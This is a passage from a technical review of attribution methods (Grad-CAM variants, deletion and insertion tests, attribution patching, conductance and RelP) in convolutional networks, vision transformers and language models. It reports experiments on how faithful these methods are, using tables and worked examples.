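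The result is an average over random weights, so it is weaker for any single network. Before Grad-CAM's final ReLU, the weighted sum at a position is as likely to be negative as positive, because the random weights have no preferred sign. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the average is positive even though the value is zero in about half of the random networks. The theorem also covers only untrained networks with a single linear layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite research showing that some networks stay close to their random starting point during training, but they also trained a realistic network rather than rely on this.

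**The masked VGG16.** This test uses a VGG16 without its last pooling step, so the first fully connected layer takes its input from a 14 by 14 grid of positions. That layer's weights for the bottom nine rows were set to zero and kept there throughout training on ImageNet, so only the top five rows can affect the prediction.

The part of the photograph that the network cannot use is less than nine fourteenths of it, because an activation in the fifth row depends on a wide region of the image, including pixels well below that row. Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced these dependencies back through the convolutions and found that the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24 per cent of the image, cannot influence the output. The network still classified 66.5 per cent of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same design without the mask. The loss may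 be small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject near the centre.

The test used two sets of 100 images, each with one image per animal class. Each image has one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the blind zone, which a heatmap might be expected to highlight by mistake.

- STACK-MIX joins the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class.
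- STACK-GEN consists of pictures from the image generator DALL·E 3, which received prompts for one animal stacked on top of another. These have no visible seam.

The error measure is the square root of the sum of squared heatmap values in the blind zone, divided by the same quantity for the whole image. This ratio can differ from the blind zone's share of the heat. A uniform heatmap would score 49 per cent even though only 24 per cent of its heat lies in the blind zone, because the square root of 0.24 is 0.49.

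| Method | Score in the blind zone, STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Grad-CAM's heatmaps therefore put more heat on the part of the image that the network uses, but they also put some outside it. A user who saw heat on the lower animal would wrongly conclude that it had helped the network to decide. Scores varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 points for Grad-CAM on STACK-MIX.

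Ablation-CAM's score shows that gradients are not the cause, because the method does not use them. It still applies one weight to every active position in a feature map, including positions that the network does not use. Opti-CAM, which searches for the weights that keep the class score highest when the heatmap masks the image, has the same flaw.

HiResCAM scores zero because the gradient is zero throughout the bottom nine rows. This holds even though the masked network has several fully connected layers, for which HiResCAM has no general guarantee. Its heatmaps are blank over 61 per cent of the image, but only 24 per cent of the image cannot affect the prediction. The remaining blank pixels can affect it through activations in the top five rows, and HiResCAM shows their contribution higher up in the picture. HiResCAM correctly identifies the grid positions the network used, and the error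 arises when software stretches the grid over the photograph.

It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary networks. Few classifiers ignore part of the grid completely, but VGG16's fully connected layers can give positions very different weights, and Grad-CAM loses those differences when it averages the gradients over positions. Networks with global average pooling don't have this problem at the last convolutional layer.

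### Deleting and restoring pixels

Few networks have a region known to be irrelevant. For networks without one, a common approach is to alter parts of the image in order of their heatmap values and see how the prediction changes. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced two such tests in 2018.

In the deletion test, a program removes pixels from the highest-ranked in the heatmap to the lowest and records the probability of the predicted class as it goes. If the highest-ranked pixels are the ones the network used, the probability drops early and the area under the probability curve is small. In the insertion test, the program starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good heatmap gives a large area.

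For example, suppose that an image consists of four equal patches. As the program deletes them one by one, the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The area under this curve is 0.25. If deleting the patches in reverse order gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, the area is 0.75.

Both tests share the weaknesses of ablation. The altered images are unlike the training data, so the network may respond to the damage as well as to the loss of evidence, and the result depends on the replacement value. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, ran the deletion test on four networks that classify defects on semiconductor wafers. When they replaced pixels with zeros, a heatmap made from a transformer's attention weights had the best (lowest) score, 0.221, and a ResNet with Grad-CAM scored 0.486. When they blurred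 the pixels instead, the ResNet had the best score, 0.559, and the transformer scored 0.693. They suggest that blurring a small defect can leave enough of it visible for the network to recognise.

The shape of the deleted region also affects the score. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared two versions of their method on brain scans. The version with finer detail scored worse on deletion (0.510 against 0.453, where lower is better), although the highest point of its map fell inside the tumour more often. They attribute the worse score to the deletion of scattered pixels, which damages a scan less than removing one solid block. On ordinary photographs, the two versions scored almost the same.

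Despite these problems, the tests match the scrambling check on the clearest failure, Eigen-CAM. In the same study, it had the worst deletion scores of the ten methods tested, 0.556 on brain scans and 0.573 on photographs from PASCAL VOC. Grad-CAM scored 0.465 and 0.361, and HiResCAM did slightly better, with 0.442 and 0.341.

### Grad-CAM against a random ordering

Deletion and insertion scores mean little without a comparison, because some networks lose confidence quickly no matter which pixels are removed. The simplest control is to delete pixels in random order. Two studies from 2026 used this control and reached opposite conclusions.

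Jia and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with random ordering on 198 wafer maps, small images in which each pixel is background, a working chip or a defective chip. Their networks included a ResNet-18 with added attention modules, a DenseNet-121, and Swin-Tiny, a transformer whose activations form a grid, as a convolutional network's do.

In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) used 200 photographs of hand signs and a small convolutional network they designed.

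| Images | Network | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, random | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | ResNet-18 | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.531 | 0.492 |
| Wafers | DenseNet-121 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.501 | 0.494 |
| Wafers | Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| Hand signs | Small convolutional network | 0.081 | 0.211 | 0.888 | 0.605 |

On the wafers, Grad-CAM did about as well as chance, and for the DenseNet its deletion score was worse than chance. On the hand signs, it did clearly better than chance on both tests. It also beat Grad-CAM++, which scored 0.110 on deletion and 0.774 on insertion even though its heatmaps focused more tightly on the fingers. Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the network used the whole hand and that the sharper heatmaps left out some of the evidence.

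Much better orderings of the pixels were possible in the wafer test, as Jia and colleagues showed by also trying RISE. This method runs the network on thousands of randomly masked copies of an image and gives high scores to pixels that tend to be visible when the network's confidence is high. Its deletion scores were 0.091 for the ResNet and 0.130 for the DenseNet. RISE had an advantage because it finds important pixels by hiding parts of the image, much as the deletion test does.

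The most likely explanation is low resolution. The wafer images are only 64 pixels wide, and Swin-Tiny's final grid is 2 by 2. Standard versions of ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 shrink an image by the same factor. A heatmap with four values can show little more than which quarter of the wafer mattered, and it cannot trace a ring of defects around the edge. The hand-sign network had a 14 by 14 grid, and a hand is a single compact object.

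The heatmaps fit this explanation. The ResNet's heatmaps looked almost the same for all nine classes, with a bright patch in the upper left corner. Their average correlation with the positions of the defective chips was 0.04. Jia and colleagues looked for a programming error and found none. They confirmed that the gradients were not zero and were computed from the class score instead of the probability.

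Grad-CAM also did better on larger images. On photographs of manufactured objects, 256 pixels wide, its deletion score for the ResNet was 0.413, against 0.886 for RISE. However, image size was not the only difference, because these networks had also been pretrained on ImageNet and only had to separate good objects from defective ones.

Resolution may not be the whole explanation, because Grad-CAM also scored no better than chance (0.492) on the wafers for a vision transformer with a 16 by 16 grid, although applying Grad-CAM to such a network raises other difficulties. The two studies also replaced deleted pixels differently, with zeros for the wafers and a blurred image for the hand signs. Neither study varied the grid, the replacement value and the type of image one at a time, so their effects can't be separated.

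The way a network is trained can affect how faithful its Grad-CAM heatmaps are, even when the architecture and the images stay the same. Shahid and Mehboob (2026), in *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?*, studied a detector of faked videos that several organisations train jointly by exchanging network updates instead of data. If the organisations' data were similar or moderately different, the heatmaps were at least as faithful as those for a network trained in one place. If the data were extremely different, the heatmaps became incoherent and, on average, misleading. A good deletion score for one network therefore doesn't guarantee a good score for another, and anyone who relies on Grad-CAM should repeat the test after retraining.

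### Comparisons with doctors' outlines

Medical researchers often compare heatmaps with outlines that radiologists have drawn around abnormalities. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) did this for chest X-rays, using a set of outlines called CheXlocalize. Grad-CAM generally located abnormalities better than the six other methods they tested, but all seven did significantly worse than radiologists who drew their own outlines. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes.

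Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested 11 networks on two sets of X-rays and one of pet photographs. If an outline contains 700 pixels, their score is the share of the heatmap's 700 highest pixels that fall inside it. On average, a random heatmap would score the share of the image that the outline covers. The table also gives each classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive image above a random negative one.

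| Images | Expected score of a random heatmap | Grad-CAM, range over networks | Classifier's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 0.181 | 0.195 to 0.349 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.297 | 0.313 to 0.458 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| Chest X-rays, pneumothorax | 0.014 | 0.009 to 0.024 | 0.77 to 0.87 |

The networks classified pneumothorax (air leaking into the space around a lung) fairly well, but Grad-CAM's overlap with the outlines was close to chance. Larger networks did not do consistently better than smaller ones. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the classifiers may have relied on something outside the outlined area, but also note that such small outlines make the score sensitive to small errors. For images of this size, the final grid of a standard ResNet has 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 2 per cent of the X-ray, more than the 1.4 per cent covered by the average outline.

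Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues counted how often a heatmap's highest point fell inside the tumour in brain scans, for three types of tumour and a final grid of 8 by 8. Their counts give some idea of how much of the mismatch comes from the grid.

| Tumour | Average size, in grid cells | Grad-CAM's highest point inside the tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Pituitary tumour | 0.90 | 1.3% |
| Glioma | 2.47 | 9.4% |
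| Meningioma | 2.98 | 46.9% |

Pituitary tumours are smaller than one cell of Grad-CAM's grid, and Grad-CAM found them about as often as a random point would. Adding a layer with a 30 by 30 grid to the researchers' own method raised the share of these tumours it found from 7.3 to 27.7 per cent. The classifier was the same in both cases, so many of the misses were due to the coarse grid rather than the evidence the classifier used.

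Gliomas and meningiomas cover a similar number of cells, so size does not explain the difference between them. Meningiomas have sharp edges, whereas gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling there. The network may have used the swelling, which lies outside the outline.

Training a network to produce better-placed heatmaps also does not establish whether they show what the network used. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish the same three types of tumour on 3,064 scans from 233 patients. They trained a second version with an added objective that rewarded the network if flipping or cropping a scan changed its Grad-CAM heatmap in the same way. Neither version used the radiologists' outlines in training.

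| Measure | Ordinary training | With the extra objective | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest point inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% | Higher |
| Share of heat inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% | Higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| Removal of whole regions | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

The heatmaps moved towards the tumours, but the results of the faithfulness tests were mixed. Insertion scores improved, deletion scores got worse, and scores on a third test, which removes whole regions instead of single pixels, did not change. The differences in insertion and deletion were no larger than the variation between groups of patients. The scores also come from two different networks, so the differences may partly reflect how each network reacts to damaged scans.

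The outlines are an especially poor standard for this collection of scans because a classifier can predict the type of tumour from information outside the tumour, including which slice of the brain someone chose for the dataset. Akter and colleagues point out that earlier research had shown this.

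## Layer attribution in transformers

A convolutional network usually has one obvious set of feature maps to score at each depth, but a transformer has several sets of units, and the same attribution method gives different results for each. Papers that apply Grad-CAM to vision transformers often do not specify which set they used. Language model researchers mostly score individual units with methods related to conductance, and some have tested the scores by switching off the highest-ranked units.

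### Tokens, blocks and the residual stream

A transformer divides its input into tokens. In a language model these are words or parts of words, and in a vision transformer they are small square patches of the image. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

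Both steps add their output to a token's numbers instead of replacing them. The running total is the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora and colleagues, writes its value after block i as

$$r^{(i)}=r^{(i-1)}+a^{(i)}+m^{(i)}$$

where a is the attention output, m is the MLP output, and r<sup>(0)</sup> is the token's initial embedding.

The MLP also has its own hidden units, and it combines their activations to produce its output. Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, has 14,336 of these units in each of its 32 blocks, while its residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token. Someone who wants to explain "layer 20" can therefore score the attention output, the MLP activations, the MLP output or the residual stream.

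A single token whose residual stream is one number, starting at e, shows how the scores differ. Attention adds a = e. The MLP has two hidden units, h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub>, both equal to e + a, and it adds m = 2h<sub>1</sub> − 1.5h<sub>2</sub>. The network's output is e + a + m, which goes from 0 to 3 as e goes from 0 to 1. Every step is linear, so gradient times activation and conductance give the same values.

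| Site | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before the block | 3 | 3 |
| Attention output | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| MLP activations | 4 and −3 | 1 |
| MLP output | 1 | 1 |
| Residual stream after the block | 3 | 3 |

Only the residual stream accounts for the whole change in the output, because every path from input to output passes through it. With many tokens, this requires including the stream at every token position. The other sites miss the information that the stream carries past them. Their scores also overlap. The attention output adds 1 to the output directly and another 0.5 through the MLP, and the MLP's score also includes that 0.5.

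Direct logit attribution avoids the overlap by counting only what each step adds to the final stream. Here, e, a and m each score 1. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* that this method misses a step's effects through later steps.

### Why individual MLP units are easier to score

Scores for single numbers in the residual stream are partly arbitrary because they depend on the choice of axes. Suppose a token's stream is (1, 1) and the output is the sum of the two numbers, so each scores 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the stream into (√2, 0). If the later weights are rotated to match, the output is still 2, but the first number now scores 2 and the second scores 0. The token's total score is 2 in both cases.

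MLP activations do not have this freedom, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is why MLP activations gave the best results of the sites they compared. They used pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", and explained the score for "are" minus the score for "is". For each site, they ranked the units by a form of Integrated Gradients, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set the others to their average activations. They needed about a hundredth as many MLP activations as MLP outputs to reproduce the model's preference.

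The choice of site also affected which layers looked important. The highest-ranked MLP activations were spread through the network, while the highest-ranked MLP outputs were mostly in the last two layers. Numbers in the residual stream ranked somewhat higher in later layers.

### Grad-CAM in vision transformers

Grad-CAM needs feature maps laid out on a grid, which a vision transformer does not have. ViT-B/16, a standard model, cuts a 224-pixel image into 14 by 14 patches. It adds a class token, which collects information from the patches through attention and is the only token the final classifier uses. To make a heatmap, researchers drop the class token and arrange the other 196 tokens in a 14 by 14 grid that matches the patches. Each of the 768 embedding dimensions then serves as one feature map.

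Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list six places in a block that could supply the activations. Users must also choose how to weight them. One option averages the gradient over the P patch tokens, and the other takes the gradient at the class token:

$$\tilde\alpha_k=\frac1P\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{patches}}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ik}},\qquad \hat\alpha_k=\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{\text{class},k}}$$

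Here A<sub>ik</sub> is the kth component of token i's embedding. The choice matters most in the last block, because after that block's attention step the patch tokens can no longer influence the class token, so their gradients are zero.

| Source of the activations | Weight from patch gradients in the last block |
|---|---|
| Normalised tokens entering attention | Usually not zero |
| Attention weights between tokens | Zero |
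| Output of each attention head | Zero |
| Normalised tokens entering the MLP | Zero |
| MLP output | Zero |
| Residual stream after the block | Zero |

With patch gradients, five of the six sources therefore give a blank map in the last block. Wall and colleagues observed nearly blank maps there and gave the same reason.

Weighting the patches' final numbers by the class token's gradients fills in the map, but the classifier never uses those numbers. Suppose that the class score is 2c<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>2</sub>, where c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> are the class token's final numbers. A patch whose final numbers are 3 and 1 gets a value of 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. The patch may have affected the class token earlier through attention, but the 5 does not measure that effect. Grad-CAM similarly highlighted a part of the image that the masked VGG16 could not use.

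Some vision transformers average the patch tokens instead of using a class token. If a linear layer directly follows the average, Grad-CAM on those tokens reduces to class activation mapping, as it does for GoogLeNet.

Other versions multiply attention weights by their gradients. For an image classifier, these are usually the weights from the class token to each patch, and each attention head supplies one map. The maps score the connections between tokens rather than the tokens' contents. In models that combine images and text, the weights can run from words to patches, which gives each word its own map. The map for "dog" shows which patches contributed through that word to the model's output, such as a score for how well a caption matches the picture.

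### What the audit found

ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks, so six sources per block and two ways of weighting each give 144 possible maps for one image and class. Wall and colleagues drew maps for a photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier that the network had classified correctly. Some highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like the reverse of a map of the dog. Maps from the middle blocks often looked more plausible than those from the last. Wall and colleagues compared the maps by eye, for one photograph, and did not test which were faithful.

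To see what researchers do in practice, Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar in April 2026 and kept papers from a few large computer vision and machine learning venues. They found 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to a vision transformer, and recorded what each paper cited in support of doing so.

| Support for using the method on a transformer | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only Grad-CAM or variants designed for convolutional networks | 101 |
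| An explained adaptation, or explicit use of an earlier one | 26 |
| A work with such an adaptation, without stating that they used it | 18 |
| Only the software library pytorch-grad-cam | 17 |
| No earlier work on Grad-CAM | 13 |

The 26 papers in the second row contained 13 distinct adaptations, five of which still did not identify the exact source of the activations. Eight other papers built on the most popular adaptation, which came from a vision-language model called ALBEF.

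A heatmap can be correct even if the paper omits a citation, but unless the paper or its code gives the settings, readers cannot tell whether two heatmaps differ because of the networks or because of the settings. Tests of faithfulness have the same problem. Jia and colleagues found that Grad-CAM did no better than chance on wafer images with a vision transformer, but they tested only one possible version of Grad-CAM.

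Of the 175 papers, 135 used the heatmaps only as illustrations. Another 23 built them into a larger method, such as one for outlining objects, where an arbitrary choice of layer can change the final result.

### Knowledge neurons

In language models, interest in scoring hidden units grew with the search for "knowledge neurons", which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2021. They wanted to find the MLP units that helped BERT, an early transformer, recall a fact such as a country's capital. Their method raises one unit's activation from zero to its actual value z̄<sub>j</sub> and adds up the gradients along the way:

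$$\mathrm{KN}_j=\bar z_j\int_0^1\left.\frac{\partial P}{\partial z_j}\right|_{z_j=\alpha\bar z_j}d\alpha$$

Here P is the probability of the correct word. If only this unit changes and the integral is exact, the score equals P(z̄<sub>j</sub>) − P(0), the drop in probability from setting the unit to zero. A single extra run could measure that drop directly. The gradients save work only if the program changes many units at once, but then the scores no longer equal the effects of removing single units.

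*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (Onami, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the method used by Dai's team as an adaptation of conductance. But conductance varies the network's input and lets the hidden activations change in response, whereas Dai's team varied the activation directly.

Dai and colleagues found that a few neurons in BERT's deeper layers supported factual recall. Influential neurons are not in the same layers in every transformer. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to two image classifiers with almost the same structure. One was first trained on labelled images and the other to fill in hidden patches, and both were then trained further on ImageNet. The highest-scoring neurons were distributed across the layers of the two networks in almost opposite ways.

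### Attribution patching

Activation patching compares two prompts, such as x, "The parents", and x′, "The parent". It runs the model on x, replaces one unit's activation with its value on x′, and measures the change in the output. Testing every unit this way takes one run per unit. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates all the changes from one run on each prompt and one backward pass:

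$$\mathrm{AP}_j=\big(z_j(x)-z_j(x')\big)\left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j}\right|_{x}$$

This is gradient times activation with the second prompt as the baseline. If a unit that detects plurals has activations of 3 and 0.5 on the two prompts and a gradient of 0.4, its score is (3 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 1. A unit that responds equally to both prompts scores zero.

Accounting for the activation makes a large difference. Jantsch and colleagues ranked the attention heads and MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on prompts about facts, switched everything off, and then restored the heads and neurons in order of rank. They measured how much of the correct word's probability came back. Attribution patching scored 81.39, while the gradient alone scored 27.62, almost the same as a random ranking (27.55). A simpler rule that ranked attention heads by the size of their activations scored 93.43, so a method can do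 well on this test without using gradients.

### Moving the input or the activations

Attribution patching uses the gradient at one prompt, so saturation can hide a unit's contribution. Two later methods average gradients over n steps between the prompts. IG-inputs, the approximation to conductance mentioned earlier, comes from Hanna and colleagues and moves the input embeddings:

$$\mathrm{IGinp}_j=\big(z_j(x)-z_j(x')\big)\,\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j}\right|_{x'+\frac kn(x-x')}$$

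Marks and colleagues' IG-activations keeps the input at x and moves the hidden activations:

$$\mathrm{IGact}_j=\big(z_j(x)-z_j(x')\big)\,\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j}\right|_{z(x')+\frac kn(z(x)-z(x'))}$$

(Arora and colleagues omit the factor 1/n from both formulas in their appendix, though they include it in the main text.)

These methods all give different results on the earlier example, the product of z<sub>1</sub> = x and z<sub>2</sub> = x<sup>2</sup>. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 1.

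| Method | z<sub>1</sub> | z<sub>2</sub> | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| IG-inputs | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| IG-activations, moving one unit at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| IG-activations, moving both units together | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Conductance satisfies completeness at a full cut. IG-activations does so only if all the units in the cut are interpolated together, and IG-inputs generally does not.

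Conductance and IG-activations also measure different things at sites that the residual stream bypasses. Suppose the stream carries x past a unit z = x, the output is xz, and x goes from a baseline of 0 to 1. IG-activations holds the stream at its final value of 1 and gives z a score of 1, which is the effect of resetting z alone. Conductance changes both together and gives z a score of ½, with the other ½ going to the stream.

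Arora and colleagues call conductance the most principled version because it follows from the chain rule and leaves the original path of Integrated Gradients unchanged. Recent benchmarks instead use IG-activations and IG-inputs, the second of which seems to have arisen independently of conductance. With the formula of Shrikumar and colleagues, conductance needs the same forward and backward passes as IG-inputs and differs only in how it combines the results, so compute does not explain why the benchmarks omit it.

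### RelP

Arora and colleagues themselves prefer RelP, short for relevance patching, which they developed at the same time as another team. It needs only one backward pass, compared with the ten they used for Integrated Gradients. The forward pass is unchanged, but the backward pass treats several nonlinear steps as linear:

- It holds the attention weights fixed, so gradients flow only through the information that attention moves.
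- It holds the scale factor of each normalisation step fixed.
- It treats the activation function SiLU, u · σ(u), as u multiplied by a fixed number σ(u), where σ is the sigmoid function.
- Where the MLP multiplies two numbers, it halves the gradient.

At u = −1, for example, SiLU outputs −0.27. Its true slope there is 0.07, so multiplying input by gradient gives only −0.07. Holding σ(u) fixed makes the slope 0.27 and the product −0.27, which matches the output. The halving rule prevents double counting in products such as z<sub>1</sub>z<sub>2</sub>. Gradient times activation credits each factor with the whole output, so halving each credit makes the two add up to the output.

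With these rules, RelP satisfies completeness without integration, though the paper's proof covers only a baseline of zero. With two prompts, the fixed numbers all come from the first prompt, so the scores need not add up to the actual difference between the outputs. RelP also gives no credit to a unit that only changes which words the model attends to.

On the test with "are" and "is", about 200 MLP neurons chosen by RelP reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly. Integrated Gradients needed more neurons to do the same. With RelP, MLP neurons described the model's behavior as compactly as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to split a model's activations into more interpretable parts.

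A second comparison used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores connections between whole attention heads and MLPs. It retains larger and larger shares of the highest-ranked connections and measures how far the reduced model's behaviour is from the full model's, with 0 being a perfect score.

| Method | Choosing a name | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Easy science | Hard science | Average |
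|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

RelP only ties with attribution patching on this benchmark, although Arora and colleagues call RelP the best method and report the best of its several variants. Averaging gradients over a path did not help here. The choice between scoring whole components and scoring the connections between them mattered more than the formula, since attribution patching averaged 0.45 when it ranked components.

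The test with "are" and "is" did not include attribution patching, so it remains unclear whether RelP chooses individual neurons better than attribution patching does. Neither test included conductance.

### Switching off the selected neurons

*Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient times activation to find neurons that help models answer questions about everyday life in different countries. To exclude neurons that only handle the multiple-choice format, it subtracts each neuron's score on the same items with the question removed. It also excludes neurons that only respond to country names.

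The researchers chose the neurons using questions about food, work and sport, and tested them on questions about education, family and holidays. In each model, they set fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing ten random selections of the same size.

| Model and test | Intact | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, cultural questions | 64.2% | 37.9% | 63.6% |
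| Gemma 3 12B, CommonsenseQA | 79.7% | 75.1% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, cultural questions | 60.2% | 32.2% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 76.7% | 52.0% | 72.8% |

In Gemma, switching off the selected neurons mainly hurt performance on cultural questions. In Llama, it hurt performance on CommonsenseQA, a general test, almost as much, so calling them culture neurons is harder to justify. Even in Gemma, the highest-ranked neuron had a positive score on only 29 per cent of the questions that Yamamoto and colleagues examined. They conclude that such neurons encode particular pieces of knowledge and do not act as a general switch for cultural questions.

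Onami and colleagues used the same kind of score on law, mathematics, medicine and other tasks, and set the top-scoring 0.5 per cent of neurons to zero. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 80.1 to 0.8 per cent. Zeroing random neurons instead lowered it only to 74.9 per cent. Accuracy on PIQA, where each question has two possible answers, fell from 78.8 per cent to zero. A model that had lost only the relevant knowledge would still guess right about half the time, so Qwen3-8B had probably stopped giving usable answers.

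In the two Qwen3 models, switching off the neurons selected for one task also ruined performance on nearly all the others. When Onami and colleagues spared the neurons that ranked highly on all seven tasks (316 of the 5,529 selected in Qwen3-8B), the damage was mostly limited to the task used for selection. But some of their baselines are doubtful. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.0 per cent on a Chinese legal test when intact and 46.4 per cent with random neurons switched off.

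Very small sets of neurons can also matter in vision transformers. Wang and colleagues chose one MLP neuron per layer for each image, using a score computed by scaling the chosen neurons' activations up from zero together. Setting these activations to zero lowered accuracy by 2.4 per cent in the network trained on labelled images and by 26.5 per cent in the one first trained to fill in missing patches. Zeroing the most active neuron in each layer instead changed accuracy by +0.07 and −2.8 per cent, respectively. Doubling the chosen neurons' activations raised accuracy, but this can't be used to improve predictions in practice because choosing the neurons requires each image's correct label.

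Their score does not satisfy completeness, because it multiplies the sum of the activations by the sum of the gradients. For the output 3w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> with activations of 1 and 2, the score is 3 × 4 = 12 instead of 5.

A fall in accuracy shows that neurons matter, but not what they do. Arora and colleagues tested more specific predictions with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, RelP selected 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing five of the six groups altered the answer as expected, but changing the "state" group left the top answer the same.

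This evidence is selective, because the team chose the neurons by hand and picked a different steering strength for each group. They also tested a single neuron from the "say a capital" group on all 50 questions in their set. On most questions, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", by changing that neuron's activation.

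## Ranking layers, and checking the ranking by intervention

Conductance alone cannot rank layers, because the scores in any two layers that carry all the information add up to the same total. Researchers therefore compare layers using other measures, such as absolute values or the change in a probability from one layer to the next. They can check a ranking by removing or replacing parts of the network. The results of these interventions agreed with the ranking in several recent experiments but not in others, sometimes because the intervention was misleading.

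### Why full layers have equal totals

By completeness, the conductances of the units in any layer that forms a full cut through the network sum to F(x) − F(x′), so the total is the same for every such layer. In the earlier three-unit network, the single input unit receives the whole change of 3, and the hidden units receive 1, 3 and −1, which also sum to 3. Conductance therefore divides the change in output among the units within a layer, not among layers.

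Adding absolute values gives different totals, but these depend on details unrelated to how much a layer matters.

| Layer | Conductances | Total | Absolute total | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hidden | 1, 3, −1 | 3 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Hidden, with h<sub>2</sub> split into two equal halves | 1, 1.5, 1.5, −1 | 3 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Hidden, with two cancelling units added | 1, 3, −1, 20, −20 | 3 | 45 | 9 |

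The hidden layer's absolute total is 5 because two units together add 4 to the output and the third subtracts 1. The excess over the net total of 3 measures this cancellation. In the last row, two new units each copy x, one with a weight of 10 and the other with a weight of −10. They leave the network's output unchanged for every input but make the layer's absolute total nine times as large. Another defect of the mean is that it falls when h<sub>2</sub> is split into two units that together contribute the same amount.

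### Branches beside a skip connection

The rule does not apply to a component that information can bypass, such as an attention or MLP step. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps as branches beside the residual stream. A branch's score can be any size because the skip connection carries the rest.

Suppose a stream starts at x, which goes from 0 to 1. The first branch adds b<sub>1</sub> = x, which makes the stream 2x. The second adds b<sub>2</sub>, twice the current stream, which makes the output 6x.

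| Branch | Conductance of the branch | Conductance of the skip connection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| b<sub>1</sub> | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| b<sub>2</sub> | 4 | 2 | 6 |

So branch b<sub>2</sub> ranks above b<sub>1</sub>, and in this linear example, removing a branch lowers the output by exactly that branch's score. But the scores overlap, as in the earlier transformer example, and add up to 7, which is more than the output.

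### Absolute conductance as a profile of a task

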